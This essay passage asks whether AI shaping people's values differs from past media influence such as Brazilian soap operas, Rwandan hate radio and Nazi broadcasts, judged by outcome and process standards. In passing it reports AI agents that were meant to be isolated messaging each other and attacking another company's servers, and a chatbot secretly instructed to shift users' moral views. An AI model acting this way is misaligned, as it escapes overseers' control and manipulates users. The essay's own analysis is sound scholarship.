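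The economist Tyler Cowen put the objection to Gopnik in the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, saying that models were already proving theorems and making small scientific discoveries. Gopnik replied that they were reproducing patterns of reasoning people had left on the web. She added that a model would impress her if it designed experiments and found out something that nobody around it knew.

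A year later, agents were doing a modest version of this. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave each of five copies of a model eight hidden mathematical functions to work out. The researchers had generated the functions at random, so the agents could not have copied the answers from the web. In the main comparison, each agent could choose only eight inputs to test per function. Its instructions mentioned a message board but did not tell it to use the board, and they did not describe any other agents.

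Some of the 13 models never posted anything. Others posted about 30 messages in a run, and three of them did much better as a result. Google's Argon 4 scored 0.63 on average without the board and 0.94 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and an agent that always answered zero would get 0.5. In another test, the researchers removed the board and left only a note from a fictitious agent, asking for data, in a shared folder, and frontier agents still communicated. Eichhorn and colleagues had a practical reason to study this, because in July 2026 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began messaging one another, and many of them went on to attack another company's servers.

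The comparison between AI and a card catalogue is out of date, because AI now does things no catalogue has ever done. The wider comparison with social technologies holds up better. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) argues that people have lived for two centuries among markets and bureaucracies, vast inhuman systems that keep expanding although they have no intentions. Systems that do things nobody decided on are therefore not new. However, AI can choose which experiment to run next or answer a stranger's note, which a market doesn't do.

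A simpler reply is to accept that AI systems can be agents but deny that this makes their influence worse. Teachers and friends are agents, and they change people's values all the time. Globo's writers were agents too, and several of them wanted to change how Brazilians thought about women. So agency, like size and profit, fails the consistency demand. Gopnik adds in Conversations with Tyler that agency is not what makes a new thing important, since a kitten is an intelligent agent and changes very little, while print changed the world. The 2026 experiment does not count against this reply, because its agents were helping one another with mathematics and had no people to influence.

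AI agents differ from soap operas in one way that might matter. Every line of a soap opera was written by someone whom viewers could blame and an employer could dismiss. If an AI agent developed a way of talking that made people want fewer children, and passed it on to other agents without being told to, no person would have chosen that influence. The company running the agents could still take responsibility for it, as Globo could for its writers, but only if someone there found out what the agents had been passing to each other.

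## The view that a value change should be judged by its results

People who judge a value change by its results care little whether anybody chose the influence behind it. They praise cable television in India because women there came to accept fewer excuses for wife-beating, and they praise the Brazilian soap operas if women ended up freer. They would say that a chatbot that caused the same changes deserved the same praise.

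One argument for this outcome standard is that people get their values from parents, neighbours, schools and luck, and few could show that they arrived at them by careful reflection. If a doubtful origin discredited a value, it would discredit almost all values, especially the ones that television replaced. Indian women who thought that bad cooking justified a beating had probably not reasoned their way to that view. Anyone who condemns the Indian change because of its cause should also ask whether she would reverse it if she could, and most people would not.

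People who judge a value change by its results consider all its consequences, including who ends up in control. A hypnotist who makes a town kinder could make it crueller next year, and they can count that danger against the change. They deny only that a change whose consequences are all good can be bad because of how people came to the value.

### Media-driven changes that people condemn

Radio and television have also had effects that almost everybody condemns. The most notorious case is Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a Rwandan station that extremists from the Hutu majority founded in 1993. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches and encouraged listeners to kill them.

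Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used differences in radio reception to estimate how much of the killing the station caused. Rwanda's hills can block the signal between a transmitter and a village, so neighbouring villages often had different reception for reasons unrelated to politics. He calculated how much of each of 1,065 villages RTLM could reach, then compared villages in the same district, allowing for their altitude and their distance from the transmitter. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for taking part, about 510,000 in the whole country.

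Participation was 12 to 13 per cent higher where coverage was one standard deviation greater. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total, to the station. About 22,000 of them were militia members, and about 16,000 of those joined because of broadcasts heard in neighbouring villages. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference.

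Other researchers doubt that radio mattered so much. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered the question, about 85 per cent said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after an official or a group of violent men recruited them in person. The most inflammatory broadcasts on record also came mainly after mid-May, when most of the victims were already dead. Straus concludes that radio had a marginal but real effect, chiefly by strengthening the extremists. That is fairly close to Yanagizawa-Drott's account, in which the station persuaded a limited number of people who then recruited others.

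*Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a later article on the website of the American free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that radio reception is a poor guide to who was listening, because Rwandans often gathered wherever the signal was good. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop and then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. The article also reports that Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model predicts the violence almost as well when reception is left out. These points make the figure of 51,000 much less certain than it looks, but neither rules out an effect of moderate size. Random errors about who was listening would normally make the estimate too small, and a cause of one tenth of the violence may add little to a model that already includes many other differences between villages.

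It is also unclear how much RTLM changed values. The station made clear that the government would not punish killers, and it threatened Hutus who refused to join in. A man who killed out of fear, or to steal his neighbour's cattle, had not necessarily come to think killing was right.

Germany is a closer comparison because radio served opposite causes there within a few years. Stations avoided politics until 1929, when the government began using them to defend the republic and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took control of the stations. Hitler, who had never been on the radio before, spoke 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with better and worse reception. They estimate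 that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9.

Under the dictatorship, radio propaganda also led more Germans to denounce Jews and to write anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. This happened mainly in towns with a long history of anti-Semitism, which the researchers identified partly by massacres of Jews during the Black Death. In towns without such a history, propaganda reduced both denunciations and letters. Adena and colleagues take this as a sign that the broadcasts changed some people's minds, for better or worse. If radio had merely told people they could persecute Jews without punishment, it would not have made anyone less willing to do so.

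The Italian case looks most like the Brazilian one. In the early 1980s, the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built Mediaset, a network that showed soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows and had no news programmes until 1991. When prosecutors tried to disconnect its transmitters, a friendly prime minister rescued it by emergency decree. In 1985 its signal reached about half the population. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compares places that could already receive Mediaset well with similar places that could not yet. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party won about one percentage point more of the vote in places with early access, and some advantage persisted over five elections. By his own account, he had not thought of entering politics until 1992 or 1993, so he can hardly have designed the programmes for that purpose.

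The effect on voting was largest among people who had been under 10, or 55 and over, in 1985. The older group grew attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi. For each standard deviation of additional signal strength, the children scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy as adults, and about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to take an interest in politics, which, unlike literacy, comes close to being a value. Berlusconi's supporters may be glad of the votes, but few people of any party want children to grow up reading worse and caring less about public life.

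These cases show that a judgment about a value change cannot depend on the medium alone, but it is harder to show that it depends only on results. RTLM and Nazi radio used threats and lies, so people who care about how values change can condemn both without looking at the consequences. The Italian case is harder for them to judge this way, because Globo and Mediaset were both commercial networks with powerful allies, and both broadcast light entertainment that changed viewers in ways nobody had planned. If someone praises one network's influence and regrets the other's, the obvious explanation is that she is judging them by their results.

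Rwanda's recent history poses the opposite problem, because a welcome result came from a dubious source. Since the genocide, an autocratic government has used the state station, Radio Rwanda, to persuade people to think of themselves as Rwandans instead of Hutus or Tutsis. It also jails people for "genocide ideology", a crime so loosely defined that it can include mocking someone. *Erasing Ethnicity?* (Blouin and Mukand, 2019) tested 438 people in 52 villages, again comparing those who had radio reception with those whose signal was blocked by hills. Villagers with reception were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a partner from the other ethnic group for a shared task. They also privately offered members of the other group 47 per cent more in a game in which players entrust money to a partner.

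Critics of the government suspect that Rwandans only pretend to get along. People in villages without reception did offer more money when others could see, but in villages with reception, public and private offers were much the same, which suggests that the trust there was real. By the outcome standard this change is good, unless it also helps keep a repressive government in power. Anyone who rejects the standard has to explain why it would be better if these villagers still distrusted one another.

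### Judging by values that the change produced

Judging a value change by its results requires someone to decide which results are good, and that person's values were also shaped by past influences. Suppose that Indian cable had carried serials in which wise husbands beat foolish wives, and that more women had come to accept beating. Two generations later, most villagers might say that television had restored order to family life, and they would be as sincere as the people who now call the real change progress. If people whose values have changed usually approve of the change, their approval is poor evidence that it was good.

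The economists who praised Indian cable did not get their own values from it, so the objection applies less directly to them than to the villagers. But they grew up with films, newspapers and television that had already spread many of the same ideas about women. When a change in values has spread through a whole society, it may be hard to find someone unaffected by it to judge the results.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied this problem in the lives of individuals. What she calls a transformative experience teaches people something they could not have known without it and changes what they care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love. Paul (2019) imagines someone whom Dracula has invited to become a vampire. The person can learn everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what it would be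 like to be one. Asking vampires whether they're satisfied won't help much either, because they will judge by the values they have as vampires.

Paul's best-known real example is having a child. A woman who prizes her independence may decide against it and be content. If she had become a mother, she might have cared more about her child than about her independence, and been content with that. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply this to law and policy. Policymakers often try to make people better off by their own standards, but that aim gives no single answer when people could be happy with either choice. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul (2021) argue that transformative experiences also limit what groups can plan, since a group cannot fully anticipate what it will come to care about.

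Better studies might not solve the problem. Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that even in a randomised experiment, the treated and untreated groups no longer match if the treatment radically changes the people who receive it, and the results do not show this. Suppose women with Globo's signal had reported greater satisfaction with their lives than women without it. They might have been living better by their old standards, or they might have acquired new standards that their lives happened to meet.

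Some value changes are less drastic than Paul's examples of becoming a parent or a vampire. An Indian woman who used to accept two reasons for a husband to beat his wife and now accepts one can remember her earlier view and explain why she thinks it was wrong. Paul's problem is more serious for changes that affect more of a person's life, such as changes in what a woman wants from her family, or in what a person cares about after taking a chatbot's advice since childhood. Some results are also bad under either set of values. A broken arm hurts whether or not the woman thinks she deserved it. Paul and Sunstein leave open the possibility that facts about welfare could settle questions that people's own judgments cannot.

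### Whether cultural disempowerment conceals itself

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, warns that AI raises the same problem. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but Sahoo argues that they may not notice a change in culture, because culture forms the preferences they would use to judge it. Someone whose values had shifted under AI's influence would want different things and might never feel that she had lost anything. Sahoo calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" and concludes that elections and consumer boycotts are not enough to stop it. Sahoo proposes that citizens' assemblies, drawn by lot, set binding rules for each new kind of cultural AI application before companies release it.

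The premise is about culture in general, so it applies equally to television. A Brazilian woman who came to want two children presumably did not feel that Globo had deprived her of four more. If a change is suspect because the people it affects cannot feel the loss, the Brazilian change is suspect too.

The values that television replaced are open to the same doubt. A girl raised among people who all thought a disobedient wife deserved a beating had little chance to see her own acceptance of that belief as a loss. Sahoo's argument therefore gives no reason to trust the values people held before a new technology arrived. This is also a problem for the citizens' assemblies, because members who met before an AI system's release would be free of its influence but would still judge it by values they had learned from schools, churches and television.

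Like Kulveit and colleagues, Sahoo singles out AI for the separate reason that it could take over people's part in making culture. This might make a loss harder to see. If people talked mostly to AI companions, they would have fewer friends to tell them that they had changed. But that depends on how far AI replaces human company, which the general point about culture does not establish.

The claim that people can't see what they have lost is also too strong, whichever technology caused the change. People rarely all change their values at once, and those who keep the old ones tend to complain. One Indian villager knew that he had begun helping with the housework since television came. Sahoo's closest precedent is social media, which the paper blames for radicalising politics and eroding trust within a decade. Many people have noticed these effects and objected to them. A loss would go completely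 unnoticed only if nearly everyone changed together and few could remember what they used to care about. Even then, the lack of complaints would be little evidence of a loss, since people don't complain about harmless changes either.

### Tests of progress

People who judge a value change by its results need a way to recognise progress that doesn't rely only on the judgement of those whose values prevailed. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell concentrate on inclusion. They count it as one important kind of progress when people extend moral concern to those they used to exclude, such as foreigners or slaves, and as another when people stop condemning things that do no harm. Buchanan and Powell argue that people tend to exclude outsiders when disease, scarcity or hostile neighbours seem to threaten them, and become more inclusive when they feel safe.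 By this test, RTLM's broadcasts were clearly regressive, because the station told Hutus that their Tutsi neighbours were vermin who were planning to attack them. But inclusion is itself one of the values that prevailed, and someone who believes in a natural hierarchy of peoples would not accept it as a neutral measure.

Elizabeth Anderson relies less on agreement about values. In her 2014 lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, she studies how the British came to reject slavery. She argues that powerful people easily mistake what suits them for what is right, and often recognise the mistake only when the people they dominate challenge them. A new moral view therefore deserves more trust if it came out of such challenges and if people who tried living by it found that it worked. The first condition concerns how the change came about, so anyone who adopts this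 test is no longer judging purely by results. The change in Indian wives' views about beating after cable television arrived does poorly on that condition, because it came from watching other people's lives on a screen rather than from confronting their husbands.

Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) suits the outcome standard better. Kitcher compares moral progress to progress in fields such as medicine, where doctors can solve problems without having an ideal of perfect health to aim for. To judge whether a change solves a moral problem, he imagines a conversation among everyone it affects. He thinks that past progress often depended on luck, so a change can pass even if it came about by accident. Applied to a change in values, the test has roughly four steps:

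1. Find out who has a complaint about the way things are.
2. Bring everyone affected into the conversation.
3. Correct any factual errors that they rely on.
4. Ask what they could all live with if each took the others' interests seriously.

### Wife-beating and family size under Kitcher's test

Women whose husbands beat them have an obvious complaint, and it doesn't depend on any value that cable brought, because the pain and fear were there before. Many of them might not have complained, since most women in the Indian survey accepted some reasons for beating. Kitcher discusses this difficulty as false consciousness, meaning that people in a bad position may have learned to think it proper. But a large minority of the women accepted no reason for beating, whether or not they had cable, and they could have complained without any help from television.

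The second step brings in husbands, children and in-laws, all of whom exist and can speak for themselves. At the third step, a husband might have to give up the belief that households fall apart unless men beat their wives, since many households manage without beatings. At the fourth, he has to take his wife's fear as seriously as his own annoyance about dinner. It's hard to see how he could then defend beating her, or how she could accept an arrangement that allowed it.

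The fourth step partly assumes that wives matter as much as husbands, which a traditionalist may dispute, so Kitcher's test is not wholly independent of modern values. But people who held the older morality didn't think beating was harmless either. Even women who thought a husband was justified in beating a wife who neglected the children thought he needed a reason. People could therefore have argued within the old morality for accepting fewer reasons, so the new attitude passes the test.

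Smaller families are a harder case. Neither the Brazilian nor the Indian evidence shows directly that television made women want fewer children. Even if it did, the change may not have solved a problem for those women. A woman who has more pregnancies than she wants has a problem, but contraception or a more considerate husband would solve it without changing how many children she wants. A woman who wanted six children and had six may have had no problem to solve. If television made her want fewer, the benefit may have gone to others, such as older children who had to share a small income.

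It's also less clear who belongs in the conversation. Grandparents may want more grandchildren, and a government may want more or fewer citizens. Philosophers disagree about whether children who will never exist have any interests. Correcting factual errors could also matter a good deal. A viewer who wanted two children because she expected to live like Globo's rich and happy small families might change her mind if she learned that the writers kept families small to suit the plot. Another viewer might still want two because she would have more time and money for each child.

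At the last step, the participants would probably agree that each couple should decide for themselves. This is a reason to welcome soap operas that showed women a choice they had not considered, but not a reason to prefer the woman who wants two children to the woman who wants six. Either could be content with her life, as in Paul's example, and neither would wrong anyone by wanting what she does.

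The same reasoning applies to AI. If a chatbot led women to reject wife-beating, its influence would pass Kitcher's test as easily as cable's did. If it led them to want fewer children, that alone would be neither progress nor a loss under the test. The change would count in the chatbot's favour if women had learned of a choice they didn't know they had, and against it if they had come to see only one option.

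## The view that how values change matters most

If a company's chatbot turned husbands against wife-beating by flattering them, hiding opposing arguments and keeping them talking until they gave in, few people would want the old attitude back. Many would still say that the company had wronged these men. Those people hold the process standard, and they would make the same complaint if the chatbot had used the same methods to change the men's taste in music.

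In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Ammann set out a version of this view. She asks only how a value change came about, so she does not have to decide whether to judge the result by the person's old values or new ones.

### Three ways to come to love jazz

Ammann imagines three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert he attends with a friend who adores jazz. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video platform starts recommending clips about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

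Most people would object only to Elsa's change, although she and Daniel end up with the same value. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the change and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel started the process himself and could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then weakened the abilities she would have needed to leave.

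Finley's case is unclear because the two parts of the test conflict. Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, and the platform chose the videos to make money. But Finley could have closed the app, and nobody used drugs or threats. How free Finley was to stop depends on how compulsive the videos were, which can vary between viewers. Ammann does not classify the case as legitimate or illegitimate, and says that legitimacy cannot depend on self-determination alone.

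Ammann's standard would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow gave each person a say. Someone who judges by results would press it. Ammann accepts this loss because she thinks a world without any standard of legitimacy risks much worse. The ability to stop can also conflict with the ability to direct. When a gambler asks a casino to ban him for five years, the ban works because he can't change his mind next week, yet most people would still call it his own decision.

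### Learning to care about something

Philosophers have found Daniel's case puzzling. He can't be listening for the sake of what is good in jazz, because he doesn't hear it yet. If he did, he would have nothing to learn. Agnes Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes a kind of reason that people in this position can have. A proleptic, or anticipatory, reason rests on a value that a person knows she only partly grasps and wants to appreciate better. Callard calls the process of learning to appreciate it aspiration, and she thinks it makes changing one's own values a rational activity instead of something that merely happens to people.

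A listener who is trying to learn to love music may need tricks to keep going, such as promising herself a good dinner after the opera. A student who takes a music course only for the credit can use the same tricks, but he would gladly take the credit without learning to like the music. The listener would feel that she had failed if she never came to like it.

Callard's account also makes some large changes look less like the leap in Paul's vampire example. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's 2018 book of the same name, discusses the book's example of becoming a parent. People who decide to have children have usually spent time imagining it and watching other people's children. Saying "let's go for it" is one step in a change that has already begun. If so, a person can help form her new values even though she cannot fully foresee them.

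Aspiration is a demanding ideal, though. A boy whose grandmother taught him to be honest did not aspire to honesty, but nobody thinks she wronged him. Callard's account explains why Daniel's change is so clearly his own, but it doesn't show that every change must be like his to be acceptable.

### The test applied to a Brazilian viewer

A woman in Minas Gerais might watch Globo's novela every evening for the story and come to want two children instead of five. She did not choose that change, and she had no inkling beforehand that small families offered something she had yet to appreciate. She agreed to the cause of the change but not to the change itself, like a patient who takes an antidepressant to sleep better and finds a year later that she cares less about her career.

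The viewer could have switched off the television at any time, and Globo would not have punished her. But people can deliberately stop a change only if they know about it, and the Brazilian study had no data on whether viewers knew. If she noticed ten years later that she now wanted a small family, she might not wish to return to her earlier preference.

Read strictly, Ammann's test counts a value change as legitimate only if the person set out to make it, or knew about it and went along. The Brazilian viewer's change then fails the test, and the changes in many of the Indian women who came to accept fewer reasons for wife-beating probably fail too. The test also rules out the change in a man who becomes more patient because he married a patient woman. A standard that rejects all these changes does not identify what made Elsa's cult objectionable.

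On a lenient reading, it is enough that the person could have walked away. The Brazilian viewer meets this condition, but so does almost anyone who uses a chatbot, since they can close the window at any time. The students in Teng and colleagues' experiment could presumably have stopped talking too, even though their chatbot had secret instructions to change their moral judgments.

The lenient reading would also excuse much of what worried Sharma and colleagues when they used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In one pattern, users had the chatbot write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and it told them how many hours to wait before sending them. These users began the conversations themselves and could have ended them. Yet some people who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things like "it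 wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because they could seldom see what users valued or what they did afterwards. Their standard is close to Ammann's. They hold that people must discover their own values, and that an AI system that substitutes its judgment for theirs risks disempowering them, even when it is meant to help.

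On a reading between the strict and the lenient one, an influence would fail if anything in it worked against the person's ability to notice it or get away from it. The cult and the chatbot with the secret instructions fail. Globo largely passes, since it neither hid its stories nor tried to isolate its viewers. Finley's platform passes if it merely had good videos, but not if it exploited a compulsion. This reading avoids the dilemma, but it cannot give one verdict for all AI systems. It supports the modest conclusion of the argument from precedent, because an AI system that hides nothing and is easy to leave would pass as well as Globo does.

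### Drama written to change its audience

*Entertainment-education* is drama written to change its audience's attitudes or behaviour. It is a harder case than Globo because its makers intend the change, while most of the audience tunes in for the story.

In the 1970s Miguel Sabido, a producer at the Mexican network Televisa, developed the best-known method of promoting a value through a serial. Admirable characters live by the value and unpleasant ones reject it. The most important characters start undecided. Over months of episodes they drift towards one side or the other, and the plot rewards or punishes them, so that viewers who share their doubts can follow them. While his serial *Acompáñame* ran in 1977 and 1978, more than half a million women enrolled at Mexican family-planning clinics, about a third more than the year before. But the government was also promoting smaller families,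 and no part of the country served as a comparison.

Researchers in Tanzania did have a comparison, because the transmitter in Dodoma did not carry the radio serial *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times") for the first two years after it began in 1993. One of the serial's main characters was Mkwaju, a truck driver with girlfriends along his route, who eventually developed AIDS. In *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning Behavior in Tanzania*, Everett Rogers and colleagues (1999) used five annual surveys of about 2,750 households and records of new clients at 79 clinics. They concluded that the serial increased contraceptive use, made listeners more confident that they could plan their families and led them to discuss family planning with their spouses.

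William Ryerson, whose Population Media Center produces such dramas, reports that contraceptive use among married women rose by 10 percentage points in the areas with the serial and did not rise in Dodoma, which until then had not received it. After the serial reached Dodoma, use there rose by 16 points. Comparing against only one region is weak evidence, because anything peculiar to Dodoma could distort the result, but the later rise makes a coincidence less likely.

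Two newer trials assigned programmes at random. For *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019) invited about 5,000 young Nigerians to screenings at 80 sites. Some sites showed *MTV Shuga*, a drama about young people and HIV, and the others showed a series with no health message. Eight months later, people who had seen *Shuga* were twice as likely to get an HIV test, and chlamydia infections among the women had fallen by more than half. The researchers also told some viewers what other young people thought about the issues. This made no significant difference, so they infer that the series worked mainly by informing people rather than by making them want to conform.

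Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2021) randomly chose eight of 16 local radio stations in Burkina Faso to run a two-and-a-half-year family-planning campaign of short spots and phone-in programmes. They report in *The Media or the Message?* that modern contraceptive use rose by 5.9 percentage points in the campaign areas. The campaign changed what women believed about contraception but not how many children they wanted, so it changed factual beliefs rather than values. People who think that how values change matters most have little reason to object to this, provided that the information was true.

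In the same trial, the researchers gave radios to some women who had none. In areas where stations carried only their usual programmes, without the campaign, contraception use was 5.2 points lower among women given a radio, and their views on the roles of men and women became more conservative. Nobody had designed these effects. A health ministry that decides not to influence its citizens' values therefore leaves those values to be influenced by whatever else is broadcast.

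Brown and Singhal (1990) opened the ethical debate with *Ethical Dilemmas of Prosocial Television*. They asked who decides which messages are good for society, whether such programmes treat all groups equally, what producers should do about unintended effects, and whether anyone should use television to steer a society's development. Their answers vary by programme, depending on the belief or behaviour promoted, who chose it and its likely effects. This view combines the process standard with the outcome standard.

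Singhal and Rogers later added the problem of "oblique persuasion", in which people believe they are only being entertained. This poses the biggest problem for the process standard. Psychologists think people absorbed in a story argue back less, and *Shuga* worked best on the viewers who were most involved in it. If a chatbot's makers chose a chatty, sympathetic style because it lowered people's guard, critics would call that manipulation.

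As a precaution, Sabido derived the values in his serials from documents such as the Mexican constitution and sought agreement from church and business leaders beforehand. Some episodes ended with a well-known person commenting on the lesson and telling viewers where to get help, which made the purpose obvious. Audiences could also draw their own conclusions. The Indian serial *Hum Log*, which used Sabido's ideas, presented a submissive mother as a warning, but many viewers admired her. Audiences are fairly free to disagree with a drama that announces its purpose, but a drama whose sponsor hides its purpose is much closer to the chatbot with secret instructions.

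### Whether an unnoticed change is wrong in itself

Both of those examples involve someone who wants to change people. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran an experiment without such a person, reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and then fill in a questionnaire about their values. For one of three dilemmas, most participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending a decision or advocating any values.

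Even so, the participants who talked with a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who read the text. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 SD, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from greater emphasis on values such as achievement and power. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their priorities shifted. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI, so this was not a lasting value change. Nobody yet knows whether hundreds of such conversations would have a lasting effect.

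Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, would object to value changes that people don't notice, even if nobody had manipulated anyone. They argue that people can judge whether a new value fits the rest of who they are only if they can become aware that it is new. A person's central commitments, which philosophers call her practical identity, shape how she sees the world and decides what to do. Values she adopts without noticing may conflict with those commitments and alienate her from them. Buijsman and colleagues consider this worse than losing a skill, because a skill may come back when the AI system is taken away, but a person with changed values may not know there is anything to repair.

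Their evidence includes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people wrote about social media with the help of an AI assistant that favoured one side. Their own opinions then leaned the same way. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, compared with 30 per cent when it didn't. Another experiment found that people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. These results show that influence can go unnoticed and can continue after people stop using the tool, but classification errors aren't values, and opinions about social media are minor ones at most.

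The philosopher Aboodi replied in a 2025 commentary that an inauthentic shift in values may be a problem when it results from manipulation, but is not a separate problem. Ordinary life gives this some support. A woman who moves from a village to a city may become more ambitious and less devout over ten years without noticing. Most people would not say she had been wronged, although they might if an employer had engineered the change.

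Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) maintain in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* that designers of AI systems should take into account people's alienation from their identity, as well as manipulation. This is plausible for a woman who is dismayed to learn how her values changed. It is less plausible for one who learns the same thing and says she likes the person she has become, although her new values may be the reason she says so.

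Much also depends on how the awareness condition is read. Buijsman and colleagues require only that a person could "in principle" notice the shift. If it is enough that an old friend or an economist could point it out to her, Globo's viewers meet the condition, and so do most users of chatbots. If she must be likely to notice it by herself, both groups may fail. The condition therefore faces the same dilemma as Ammann's test.

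Aboodi's second objection is that only WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures worry about autonomy and authenticity in this way. Buijsman and colleagues had argued almost the reverse, that people outside these cultures are most at risk. Language models tend to reflect American values, so a user in another country has more to lose by absorbing them.

Both could be right. A young man in Lagos might ask an American chatbot for advice for years and come to think that he no longer has to support his parents. His parents may object that he has forgotten his duty, without mentioning autonomy, and they would object however he came to forget it. Their complaint is about the result, so it does not show that they share the process standard. But people in every culture resent being tricked, and if the company behind the chatbot had hidden its aims from the son, his parents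 could object to that too.

### Influence with no manipulator behind it

If only manipulation is wrong, much of algorithms' influence may escape blame because nobody intended it. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, discusses a fictional woman, Alice, who wants to spend her free evenings learning French. Her social media feed shows her photographs of one friend after another at parties until she feels her life is dull. Then it shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. The algorithm had learnt that people like Alice click on such advertisements in the evening after seeing photographs of friends at parties.

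It is hard to say who manipulated her, because philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, the employees may never have foreseen this effect, and few people would confidently say the algorithm has any intentions. Graff proposes to judge the influence itself. On this view, influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, at least when there is no good justification for it. Graff compares this to negligence. A landlord whose building collapses on the tenants is to blame even if he meant them no harm.

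In this account, an autonomous person can act for good reasons, and her decisions fit her wider plans and commitments. A feed can undermine the first condition by spreading falsehoods or playing on irrational fears. It can undermine the second even when it gives her a good reason to do something else. Suppose she is learning French, and the feed suggests an enjoyable concert whenever she feels too insecure to keep studying. One missed evening hardly matters, but if this happens every week, she may stop thinking of herself as someone who cares about languages.

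Globo does fairly well in this comparison, but not perfectly. It made small families look rich and happy, which is a poor reason to want one. But it broadcast the same episode to everyone at the same hour, so it could not choose a moment when a particular woman felt lonely. The effect on births was also hard to predict in 1970. Economists have since measured it, so a broadcaster that did the same today could not claim ignorance. Even then, on Graff's account, the broadcaster would not be at fault merely for changing what viewers wanted, because autonomous people revise their plans when they learn of other ways to live.

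Graff wrote about social media feeds, and the argument applies to a chatbot only as far as the chatbot works like a feed. A company takes the kind of risk Graff describes if it trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking and the chatbot learns to bring up their loneliness at bedtime. The company doesn't take that risk with a chatbot that answers a question about contraception without trying to prolong the conversation.

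### Good results and the right to influence

A company that took every precaution and improved people's values might still be asked what entitled it to do so. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance does not give anyone the right to govern. Abiri uses the word legitimacy differently from Ammann, calling power legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. A perfectly benevolent AI system could therefore lack legitimacy.

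Abiri's main example is social media, which gave far more people a chance to speak but still provoked a revolt against the few companies that set the rules. Abiri proposes making the rules for powerful AI systems in institutions that the public already accepts, explaining them in terms that people know, and letting those affected challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. The proposal covers private companies as well as governments, since a search engine can determine what people find out about voting or their health.

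Applied to value change, the argument means that a company cannot justify steering its users' values by pointing to good results. One reply is that rulers owe people this kind of legitimacy and entertainers do not, because a ruler's decisions bind people who disagree with them, while a reader can stop reading. People don't question Tolstoy's right to change his readers' views of marriage, for example. Globo's writers could offer the same defence, since their viewers could stop watching, although Globo's licences came from a military government.

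Chatbots can fall on either side of this line. A chatbot that tells stories is entertainment, and its maker needs no mandate. If people must use a chatbot to claim a pension, it has power over them, and they can reasonably ask who wrote its instructions. A chatbot that people choose to consult for advice is at first closer to entertainment, but it becomes more like a ruler if people depend on it so much that they can't realistically stop using it.

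Entertainment-education can have features of both acceptable and unacceptable influence. Tanzanians were free to turn off the soap opera *Twende na Wakati*, but the state radio station broadcast it to support a population policy the government had adopted in 1992. The country did not hold a multi-party general election until 1995, two years after the first episode.

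## The view that the earlier changes were not clear progress

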